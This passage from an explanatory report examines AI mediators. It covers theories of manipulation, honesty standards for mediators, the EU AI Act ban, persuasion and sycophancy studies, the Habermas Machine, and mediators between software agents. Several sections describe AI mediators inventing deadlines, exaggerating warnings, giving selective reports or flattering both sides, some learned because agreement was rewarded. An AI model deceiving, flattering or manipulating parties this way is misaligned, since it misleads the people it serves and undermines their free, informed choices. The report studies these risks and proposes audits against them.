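| False deadline | Yes | Yes, a false belief and needless hurry | Partly, by cutting short the time to think |
| Flattery | Only if the baker doesn't notice | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Partly, by working on feelings |

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. The baker knows the mediator wants a lower price but can't see the gap between "almost certainly" and 40 percent.

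The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects to the hidden-influence account because people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are hard to miss. The account's defenders can answer that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so giving in is still their own decision. This answer is less convincing for software, because a chatbot can ask for the same $500 twenty times without tiring, and the baker may give in from exhaustion despite knowing exactly what it is doing.

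In some versions of this account, a hidden intention is enough for manipulation. Even the true warning might then count as manipulation if the baker thinks the mediator has no stake in the outcome, when its developer has rewarded it for reaching agreements.

Robert Noggle considers influence manipulative when it makes beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but grants that it explains many standard cases.

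Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. If it is the influencer's, we would need to know what a language model "regards" as false, which is hard to establish. If the standard is objective truth, an honest mediator counts as manipulating someone whenever its evidence misleads it. A workable compromise for an AI mediator is to ask whether it leaves a party with a belief or feeling that the mediator's own evidence doesn't support, which an auditor with access to the records can check.

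According to the third account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers things like subliminal messages but none of the five acts. A baker who lowers the price after an exaggerated warning, for example, is reasoning well from a false premise. If the account is read more broadly to cover every non-rational influence, it includes too much. A mediator who calms an angry seller by acknowledging their feelings would be a manipulator, and so would anyone who dresses up for a job interview.

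The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a fourth view, that pressure short of coercion can be manipulation, which would include some of the threats and fines in the previous section. Separating pressure from manipulation is more useful here because they need different remedies. Reducing a fine, for example, eases pressure but doesn't correct a false deadline.

### What professional standards require

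The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) start from self-determination, meaning that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". A mediator must not undermine this to raise settlement rates or fees. A mediator also must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, or pass on anything said in a caucus without the speaker's consent.

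Mediators must also turn down cases they can't handle impartially. This excludes the openly biased mediator whose warnings are most credible in Kydd's model. The standards advise against fees that depend on the result, and the online service described earlier seems to go against that advice by charging extra for larger settlements.

Family mediators have stricter rules on pressure. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) forbid mediators to pressure parties into settling. A mediator must tell the parties that they can withdraw at any time and reject any proposal, including the mediator's own, and should offer them time to reflect before signing.

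The most detailed guidance on honesty is the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), which applies to lawyers who mediate. A lawyer negotiating for a client may understate the client's willingness to compromise, because the other side expects bluffing, but a lawyer-mediator can't bluff this way, because parties who have been told the mediator is neutral have no reason to be on their guard. For example, the mediator can't say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" while knowing it isn't.

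The mediator may still relay a party's bluff, but must make clear whose claim it is and must not suggest that it is credible. This matters for language models because they summarise constantly, and a summary can drop the attribution. Suppose the café owner says "$7,000 is final" and the mediator has evidence that it isn't. The mediator may say "They say $7,000 is final", but if it shortens this to "$7,000 is final", it is making a false statement itself.

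Under the opinion, lawyer-mediators also should not say that a settlement is in a party's best interest, since the party might mistake them for their own lawyer. Ellen Waldman, a mediator, doubts that this rule achieves much. In her example from *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026), a mediator may predict damages of $250,000 to $500,000 but may not add that accepting $400,000 is therefore in the party's best interest, even though the prediction may already make that conclusion obvious.

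None of these rules was written for software that mediates by itself. Even for lawyers, Opinion 518 is persuasive guidance, not binding law, as the dispute-resolution company JAMS notes in *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*. Under the Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, human mediators who use AI should disclose it, obtain informed consent and let uncomfortable parties opt out, but a party's consent to an AI mediator does not permit it to mislead them.

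### Whether a mediator may tell useful lies

Practitioners have long disagreed about honesty in caucus. *Defining the Ethical Limits of Acceptable Deception in Mediation* (Cooley, 2004) calls consensual deception the essence of caucused mediation, because each party knows the mediator may be keeping the other side's secrets and accepts this as a condition of taking part. Cooley also argues that what is true can change during a session. For example, a party who sincerely refuses to take less than $50,000 may leave happy with $37,500. Cooley concludes that any standard of honesty should leave room for what the mediator Robert Benjamin calls the "noble lie", which helps the parties cooperate.

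When Cooley wrote, neither of the two mediators' codes he examined gave specific guidance on truthfulness. Lawyers were divided about bluffing. In a 1988 survey that Cooley describes, 15 legal experts considered whether a lawyer whose client would pay $750,000 could deny, if asked directly, that the client had authorised that sum. Seven said the lawyer could, six said the lawyer could not, and two gave qualified answers.

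The American Bar Association has changed its position too. In 2006, its ethics committee said that the rule against dishonesty should be no stricter for a lawyer acting as a mediator than for one representing a client, but Opinion 518 says it should be stricter for the mediator.

Cooley's argument from consent justifies a mediator in withholding information, because parties who agree to confidential caucuses know that the mediator will do so. But that agreement gives them no reason to expect that the mediator may invent a deadline. Consent also means little from a newcomer who doesn't know the usual practices of mediation.

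*Trick or Treat* (Coben and Love, 2010) proposes two questions about any mediator's move: does it help the parties understand their choices and decide for themselves, and is it free of trickery? The more secret a move is, the more suspicious Coben and Love are of it. They also worry about moves that affect a newcomer more than someone who mediates regularly. An AI mediator could make that difference very large. An airline that has seen the same system handle 10,000 refund disputes may have learned to ignore its warning that "they'll almost certainly walk away", while the passenger is hearing it for the first time.

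One of their examples is the well-known trick of presenting one side's proposal as the mediator's own, which some mediators do because people tend to undervalue an offer that comes from their opponent. Coben and Love would avoid the lie by raising the idea as a hypothetical, without saying whose it is, or by asking the party whether they would value it differently if it came from the mediator. A developer can write either alternative into an AI mediator's instructions, so they have little excuse for telling it to lie.

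In a harder case, a plaintiff told the mediator Margaret Shaw that he was having trouble paying his mortgage. When the talks later stalled, Shaw reminded him that the money on offer would pay it off. Coben and Love approve, because the reminder helped him see the offer differently. It also seems acceptable on Noggle's account, since the mortgage was relevant to his choice. But an AI mediator can remember every worry a party has mentioned and raise each one when it is most likely to win a concession. Each reminder might be fair on its own, but if the mediator raises only the worries that favour settling, it gives the party a one-sided picture of their own circumstances.

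### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To fall under it, a system must meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
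- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban, with a similar harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

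A false deadline is plainly deceptive, but a baker who loses $500 because of one has probably not suffered significant harm, while a parent who gives up time with a child might have. Small losses across many people are harder to classify. If an airline's mediator costs each of 100,000 passengers $50, the total is $5 million. The Act covers harm to groups and mentions harm that accumulates over time, so an operator would take a risk by assuming that only individual losses count.

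The word "purposefully" could also cause disputes. Suppose nobody told an AI mediator to exaggerate, but it learned to do so because its developer rewarded it for reaching agreements. The operator could deny that the exaggeration was purposeful. A regulator could reply that the Act covers distorting effects as well as aims, and that the operator kept using the system after seeing its transcripts.

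The ban therefore leaves many dishonest acts untouched. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection or fraud, may still apply to them.

### How conversational AI changes minds

Recent experiments show that AI can persuade people without exotic psychological tricks. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims.

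The same methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that makes as many claims as it can may run out of reliable ones, so this doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

Lin and colleagues found something similar in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

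Neither study involved a dispute in which people had something to lose. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer, because participants earned money for correct quiz answers. A language model or a paid human tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The model was more persuasive in both cases, so it raised participants' earnings when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

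The implications for mediation are inferences. If a developer rewards a mediator whenever a party concedes, the mediator may learn to give the party a long list of reasons, some of them unsupported. This would look like rational persuasion, and the party would have few ways to check the reasons. The baker can't look up what the café owner said in private the way a voter can look up a claim about tax policy. Limiting the mediator to claims it can trace to a document or to a statement it has permission to repeat would therefore help, though it would probably make the mediator less persuasive.

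### A mediator that agrees with everyone

Chatbots can also mislead people by telling them they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

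Those participants were seeking advice, and the other person in the conflict had no access to the chatbot. In mediation, the same system may talk privately with each side. In Fearon's $100 dispute, if both sides correctly estimate their chances of winning at 50 percent, there is a $40 range in which they can agree. If the mediator's sympathy raises each side's estimate of its own chances to 60 percent, the range shrinks to $20, and at 70 percent it disappears. Someone who read only one of the two conversations might see nothing wrong except that the mediator was a little too warm.

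No mediation study has tested this whole sequence. The closest is Bergen and Kraus's experiment, which suggested that talking to an AI may make students less willing to compromise. But the experiment covered only one side's preparation, so it is still an inference that sycophancy in both caucuses would cause more impasses.

Sycophancy is also hard to classify under the accounts of manipulation. The flattery in the oven example was meant to win a concession, but a sycophantic mediator may aim only to please whoever is typing, and may make agreement less likely. Accounts that require an intention would not count this as manipulation. The standard suggested above would, whenever the mediator makes a party more confident than its evidence supports.

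A human mediator who uses an AI assistant could have a related problem. Robert Bergman's *AI and Confirmation Bias* describes a mediator who tells a chatbot that one party is manipulative and asks how to deal with them. The chatbot accepts the description and advises limiting that party's influence. The example is invented, and Bergman's company sells mediation software, but the risk is plausible because the chatbot has heard only the mediator's version.

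A developer could have the AI mediator present each party with the other side's best argument before commenting on that party's own case. If the mediator forecasts the outcome, an auditor can compare what it tells each side. If it tells both sides they have a 65 percent chance of winning, the forecasts add up to 130 percent, so at least one is wrong.

### Four checks on a mediator's influence

The first check is whether the influence would survive disclosure to both parties. Coben and Love suggest distrusting any covert move that would later make a party feel tricked. The exaggerated warning and the false deadline fail this check, and so does the selective report once the baker learns about the cracked door. The flattery fails when the two parties compare what they were told. The check has to be about the mediator's method, because disclosing the content would expose legitimate confidences.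 It misses open nagging, which is already disclosed, and it can miss the effects of wording. Patients may be more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent death rate, and a surgeon could admit without embarrassment to choosing the first description.

An auditor can also compare what the mediator said in each caucus with the record. This catches invented deadlines, exaggerated warnings, and summaries that present a party's bluff as fact. It misses selective reports unless the auditor also looks for omissions. To find them, the auditor can show one reader only what the baker heard and another everything the mediator was free to say, then ask each how likely the café is to walk away. If the first says 70 percent and the second says 40, the mediator misled the baker without lying. Comparing statements with the record also misses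 flattery that makes no factual claim, and lies that a party told and the mediator accurately relayed.

Asking whether a party can refuse without penalty mainly detects pressure. A good test from the family mediation standards is whether the mediator told the parties that they could leave or reject any proposal. But all five acts in the oven example pass. The baker is free to refuse after the false deadline, but believes that refusing will end the talks. The check also doesn't distinguish a secret penalty from a small one that both parties knowingly accepted in advance.

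The last check is whether the party still endorses the deal later. An operator could ask the baker after a few months, then reveal whatever the café owner has agreed to release and ask again. If the baker was satisfied before learning about the cracked door but not after, the selective report probably mattered. Regret alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the price of used ovens may have risen since the deal. A satisfied baker may still have been manipulated, because manipulation can lead to a good deal. Coben and Love describe a mediator who privately congratulates both sides to prevent regret, despite believing that only one did well. An AI mediator could do the same after every settlement, which would make parties more likely to endorse their deals without improving the deals.

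## Drafting common ground for a group

The mediators discussed so far have worked between two parties. A school board or a residents' association may contain dozens of people who disagree. They often need a text that most of them can accept, and a mediator who writes one is practising formulation.

An earlier study, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), gave AI a smaller role in political conversations. An assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive online conversation, who could accept, edit or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents make their case in public. Their positions on the policy didn't change. Because the assistant helped people communicate, its role was closer to facilitation.

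Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes the position that a group then votes on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built and tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

### How the Habermas Machine works

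A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process then takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
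5. The group members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person writes a private critique of it.
7. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The machine first simulates an election with predicted votes, and then people vote in a real one. The simulated election did the most to increase people's endorsement of the statements. The machine's two models were versions of Chinchilla, which was already dated in 2024, but they did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model given only written instructions. Training on people's rankings seems to have mattered more than size, though the comparison may not hold for the models of December 2026.

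### A vote among three residents

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are deciding whether to close their high street to cars, and the machine has drafted three statements:

- **Close:** ban cars permanently.
- **Trial:** ban cars at weekends for six months, then review.
- **Open:** let cars stay and widen the pavements.

From their written opinions, it predicts these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
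|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close | Trial | Open |
| Ben | Open | Trial | Close |
| Chloe | Trial | Open | Close |

Each statement has one first-place vote, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer Trial to Close, and Ana and Chloe prefer Trial to Open, so Trial wins both comparisons by two votes to one. A statement that beats every other wins, so the machine returns Trial.

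Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because the wins run in a circle. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins by the weakest win in each. It also stops near-copies from splitting the vote. If eight of the 16 candidates were versions of Trial, counting only first choices could split Trial's supporters among all eight and let a less popular idea win.

The result depends on the predictions. If the second model wrongly predicted from Chloe's paragraph that she would rank Open first and Trial second, Open would beat both alternatives and win. The residents' own vote could correct this mistake, but only if Trial was among the statements they saw.

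### What the 2024 experiments found

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement against a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | People preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the initial one | 1,692 in 349 groups | People preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
| Revision with critiques against revision without | 245 in 50 groups | People ranked the version with critiques higher |
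| Reading each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement within groups didn't rise |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the 56 percent result doesn't show that the AI would outperform a professional. The AI's statements were also about 20 words longer on average, and people tended to prefer longer statements, but Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length and still found that people endorsed the AI's statements more. Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

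The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person changing sides usually moves the score by 40, so the average effect is about the same as one person joining the larger side in every fifth discussion. In one of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

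Opinions did not converge in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But those members never discussed the opinions, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. The effect may not need AI either, since opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

The researchers also checked whether the statements ignored minorities. They used software to place each opinion and each statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". People in the minority made up 29 percent of their group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the initial statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36 percent. This measure is rough, because an opinion's place on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed.

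People's own views, however, shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Members of the minority could therefore gain influence over the draft's wording and still lose supporters.

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and agreement within groups rose much as it had in earlier experiments. Separate groups also moved in the same direction on five of the questions. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

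These shifts could be due to good arguments or to a political slant that the machine introduced into every group's statement. The researchers found no significant link between the political lean of the statements a group saw and the direction in which the group moved, which is evidence against a slant but doesn't rule it out. The assembly had no control group, and it left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

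### Letting people talk to each other

In all these experiments, people dealt only with the machine, so they had no chance to build trust with each other or practise settling disagreements themselves. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to the 2024 paper, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role.

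Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that AI mediation loses some of the trust and empathy of a face-to-face meeting, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. They reply that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying how others will react, and that a meeting small enough for real conversation excludes most of the people the decision affects.

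A designer can also use AI to prepare people for a conversation rather than to replace it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. Participants then discussed a policy by text in groups of three.

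The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with more developed reasons for their views. About 62 percent of them scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Written reflection made no detectable difference. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, which are the ones that need a mediator.

The chatbot didn't change opinions more than the video overall, with average shifts of 0.73 and 0.79 points respectively on a seven-point scale, but more of the change among chatbot users came before the discussion began. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards the style of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

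AI can also moderate the discussion itself. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to select a candidate, and only one was correct. With either of two AI facilitators, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) chose correctly, compared with 32.6 percent of groups without one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.7 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 6.3. This is encouraging, but most groups that want a mediator are arguing about something that has no correct answer, so nobody can check their agreement this way.

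### How a drafter can steer the outcome

Whoever drafts the candidates can influence the result without changing any votes. If the machine leaves out Trial, the residents must choose between Close and Open, and Open wins by two to one. In the 2024 experiments, the only safeguard on the choice of candidates was a rule against exact duplicates. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that people may feel unrepresented by the candidates even if the vote is fair, and recommend that the candidates reflect the range of views in the group.

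A live moderator can also steer a group. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions by text, and groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donations. In the larger of two studies, 675 people held discussions with an AI that summarised what was said, with an AI that asked questions when it detected problems such as premature agreement, and with no AI.

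Neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely without help. But both changed how groups allocated the money, an effect that would not have shown up in a measure of agreement alone. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than with no AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AIs gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. If one person proposes giving a charity 10 percent and the moderator includes that figure in its summary, the others may start to treat it as the group's. This would be hard to call manipulation by the standards of the previous section, because an accurate summary can have the same effect. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so another study should confirm the size of the effect.

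Participants preferred having an AI moderator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among the three members than without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That phrase may be too harsh, because a quiet member whose only point appears in the summary may have more influence without sending more messages. Either way, an operator shouldn't take participants' approval as evidence that the moderator was neutral.

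Somebody has also chosen the system's aim on the group's behalf. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply in the same paper that common ground can include a clear account of what the group still disagrees about. The machine could write such an account, but it was trained to maximise approval, and a list of disagreements might get less approval than a pleasant general statement.

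### When vague wording wins

Suppose the machine adds a fourth statement for the residents: "The high street should be safe, lively and fair to everyone." Call it Pleasant. It is nobody's favourite, but each resident ranks it second:

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close | Pleasant | Trial | Open |
| Ben | Open | Pleasant | Trial | Close |
| Chloe | Trial | Pleasant | Open | Close |

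Pleasant now beats each of the others by two votes to one. The voting rule has worked correctly, but the council still doesn't know whether to put up barriers.

The 2024 statements were informative, but Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland ones. They propose working in stages. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check what happened to their table's statement at each stage, but each stage could also remove a little more detail. Nobody seems to have tested the process at that size.

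Drafts for large groups may also lose minority views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority. The summaries didn't use the Habermas Machine's votes and critiques, which would need to prevent this loss.

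*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial in a much harder setting, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one with about 120 people. Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. An algorithm picked out answers with support in every group, and GPT-4 condensed them into a few specific statements. Reviewers from all sides checked the wording before a final vote, which did not involve AI.

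Konya and colleagues scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, because overall support can hide a smaller group's disagreement. Suppose all 80 voters in one group agree with a statement, but only 16 of the 40 in the other group do. Overall support is 80 percent, but the statement scores 40 percent. By this measure, five joint demands to world leaders each scored at least 90 percent. Participants ranked a specific demand first, "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages."

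Konya and colleagues found that people agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements". A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion scored 84 percent, the lowest of the ten published statements, while recognising both peoples' right to self-determination scored 96 percent. The participants had chosen to work for peace, so they don't represent the wider populations. The trial also had no control group, so it shows that such a process can work during a war, but not how much the AI contributed.

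Conversation mattered in the trial too. Israeli participants had said they would not accept any justification of the attack of October 7, 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed this, some worried that it would also rule out explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that justifying the attack means claiming it was morally right, while explaining it means only describing its causes. An endorsement score would not have shown that voters could understand "justification" in two different ways.

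### Agreeing with a text and acting on it

People can endorse a statement without committing to act on it. If Ben votes for Trial, he hasn't promised to keep his delivery van off the street on Saturdays. Tessler and colleagues (2026) answer that the machine's statements are proposals to discuss, amend or reject, and that nobody should treat them as binding. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the experiments can show about mediation.

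The experiments mainly test formulation by an outsider, and the results support it. A third party who has read everyone's private opinion can write a text that a small group prefers, and people's views then move closer together. The experiments don't test whether parties believe a mediator's warnings about resolve, because the machine gave none. They also don't test leverage, which the machine lacked, or compliance, because participants had nothing to carry out afterwards.

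The participants also had little reason to lie. If the decision affected a real street, Ben might falsely write that a trial would be even worse than permanent closure because shopkeepers couldn't plan. The machine would then predict that he ranks Open first, Close second and Trial third. Close would beat Trial, Trial would beat Open, and Open would beat Close, each by two to one. The Schulze method would produce a three-way tie, and breaking it at random would give each option a one-in-three chance. Lying would therefore benefit Ben if he likes Trial less than the average of Open and Close. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with practice.

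Larger processes also take more of people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so participants don't have to keep reading and replying. But this makes it even less clear what a person has committed to when their representative agrees.

### Running the process and spotting false consensus

These steps combine the safeguards above. No study has tested them together.

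1. People from every side review the question and the background material before anyone answers.
2. Participants write their opinions in private, with a chatbot that asks questions if they want one, and then talk to each other.
3. The machine drafts candidates that lean towards each main view, plus one that states what the group still disagrees about.
4. Participants see how the machine has predicted they would rank the candidates, and correct any mistakes.
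5. They criticise the leading draft, and the machine revises it.
6. Everyone votes on the final text. A person or a simple program counts the votes and reports support separately for each side.

A text can win a high final vote even when people disagree about what it means. The most direct check is to ask each person in private how the text would apply to a particular case. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all endorse the Pleasant text, the organiser could ask each of them whether it allows a delivery van on the street on Saturday morning. If Ana says no and Ben says yes, they still disagree about what to do, even though they endorsed the same words.

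The organiser can test whether a statement is merely bland by showing it to a group that started with the opposite view. Suppose a group that mostly wanted to ban cars rates its own statement 6 out of 7, and a group that mostly wanted to keep them rates it 5.9. The groups may have found real common ground, or the statement may be too vague to divide anyone. The question about the delivery van would help the organiser tell which.

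An organiser can check whether an AI drafter influenced the result by running the drafting again from the same opinions, with a different model or a different set of candidates, and seeing whether the winning draft still recommends the same thing. For a live AI moderator, it is better to have some groups meet without the AI and compare what the groups decide as well as how much they agree. If groups with the moderator consistently give one charity less money than groups without it, the organiser should find out why before using the moderator again, even if participants liked it.

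## Mediating between software agents

In December 2025, about seventy people let agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, buy and sell for them. Each person told an agent what to trade, at what prices and in what manner, then left it to bargain directly with the other agents as a delegate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in a week, according to *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), and the owners then exchanged the goods.

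A mediator between software agents could do things that a mediator between people can't. An agent can let the mediator control its next move and read its code or logs, and it can exchange dozens of messages before its owner reads the first one.

### A mediator that moves for the parties

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that asks agents for the right to act on their behalf and then follows a rule fixed in advance. It can't force anyone to take part, so it fits the definition of a mediator used so far. But an agent that delegates gives up control of its move, which is closer to accepting arbitration than to taking part in human mediation.

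The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies' agents have agreed to swap data, and each can send all of it (cooperate) or hold some back (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more points by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each.

The two agents can now also delegate to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf. The table shows what an agent gets from each choice.

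| Agent's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If both agents delegate, each gets 3, and an agent that withdraws gets only 1. This is a mediated equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by withdrawing while the others delegate. The equilibrium depends on how the mediator acts for an agent that delegates alone. If the mediator cooperated in that case too, the agent that withdrew could defect and get 5.

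Two agents that expect each other to defect still have no reason to switch to delegating, because delegating and defecting both earn 1 point against a defector. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, consider mediators that can also promise payments. If the mediator promises 0.1 points to any agent that delegates alone, delegating earns more than the alternatives whatever the other agent does. Both agents then delegate, so the mediator never has to pay.

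### Agents that desert as a group

With more than two agents, some might deviate together. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore looked for outcomes from which no group can deviate in a way that benefits every member, and proved that mediators can produce them in a wide range of settings.

The results are best when the agents are interchangeable. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example, shown here with ten agents. Each agent has one job to run on either of two servers. The fast server causes no delay unless all ten use it, in which case every job is an hour late. The slow server always makes a job 1.1 hours late. Each agent does better on the fast server whatever the others do, so all ten choose it, and the total delay is ten hours. A mediator can send one job, picked at random, to the slow server. This cuts the total delay to 1.1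 hours and each agent's expected delay to less than seven minutes.

To get every agent to delegate, the mediator has to threaten that if one refuses, it will send the other nine agents' jobs to the fast server. The agent that refuses then loses at least an hour. But if that agent also uses the fast server, the other nine lose an hour each, which the mediator could have prevented by moving one of their jobs. Like the rule that requires a mediator to let some talks fail, the threat works only if the agents believe the mediator will carry it out.

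*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a gentler rule. Each agent states the move it would make alone and whether the mediator may change that move. The mediator changes the delegators' moves only if none of them ends up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would say they intend to defect, and the mediator would switch both to cooperating.

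Mediators achieve less when the agents differ. Davis and colleagues studied two jobs of different sizes on servers whose delay rises in proportion to their load. In the worst case, the best outcome a mediator can sustain is about 21 percent worse than the optimum. With other patterns of delay, a mediator may be unable to improve on what the agents could sustain by themselves.

What a mediator can achieve also depends on what it can observe. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs to see only who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that this is true of almost no other game if delegating must be safe for every group of agents, whatever the rest do. In other games, the mediator must also see the non-delegating agents' moves before it acts, and in many of them even that isn't enough. A platform that relays every order could see those moves, but a mediator between two companies' separate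 systems probably couldn't.

### Mediators that learned their rules

The mediators above follow rules worked out on paper. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the agents it served. The mediator and agents were small neural networks that learned simple games and couldn't hold a conversation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to delegate to the mediator about 96 percent of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both agents delegated.

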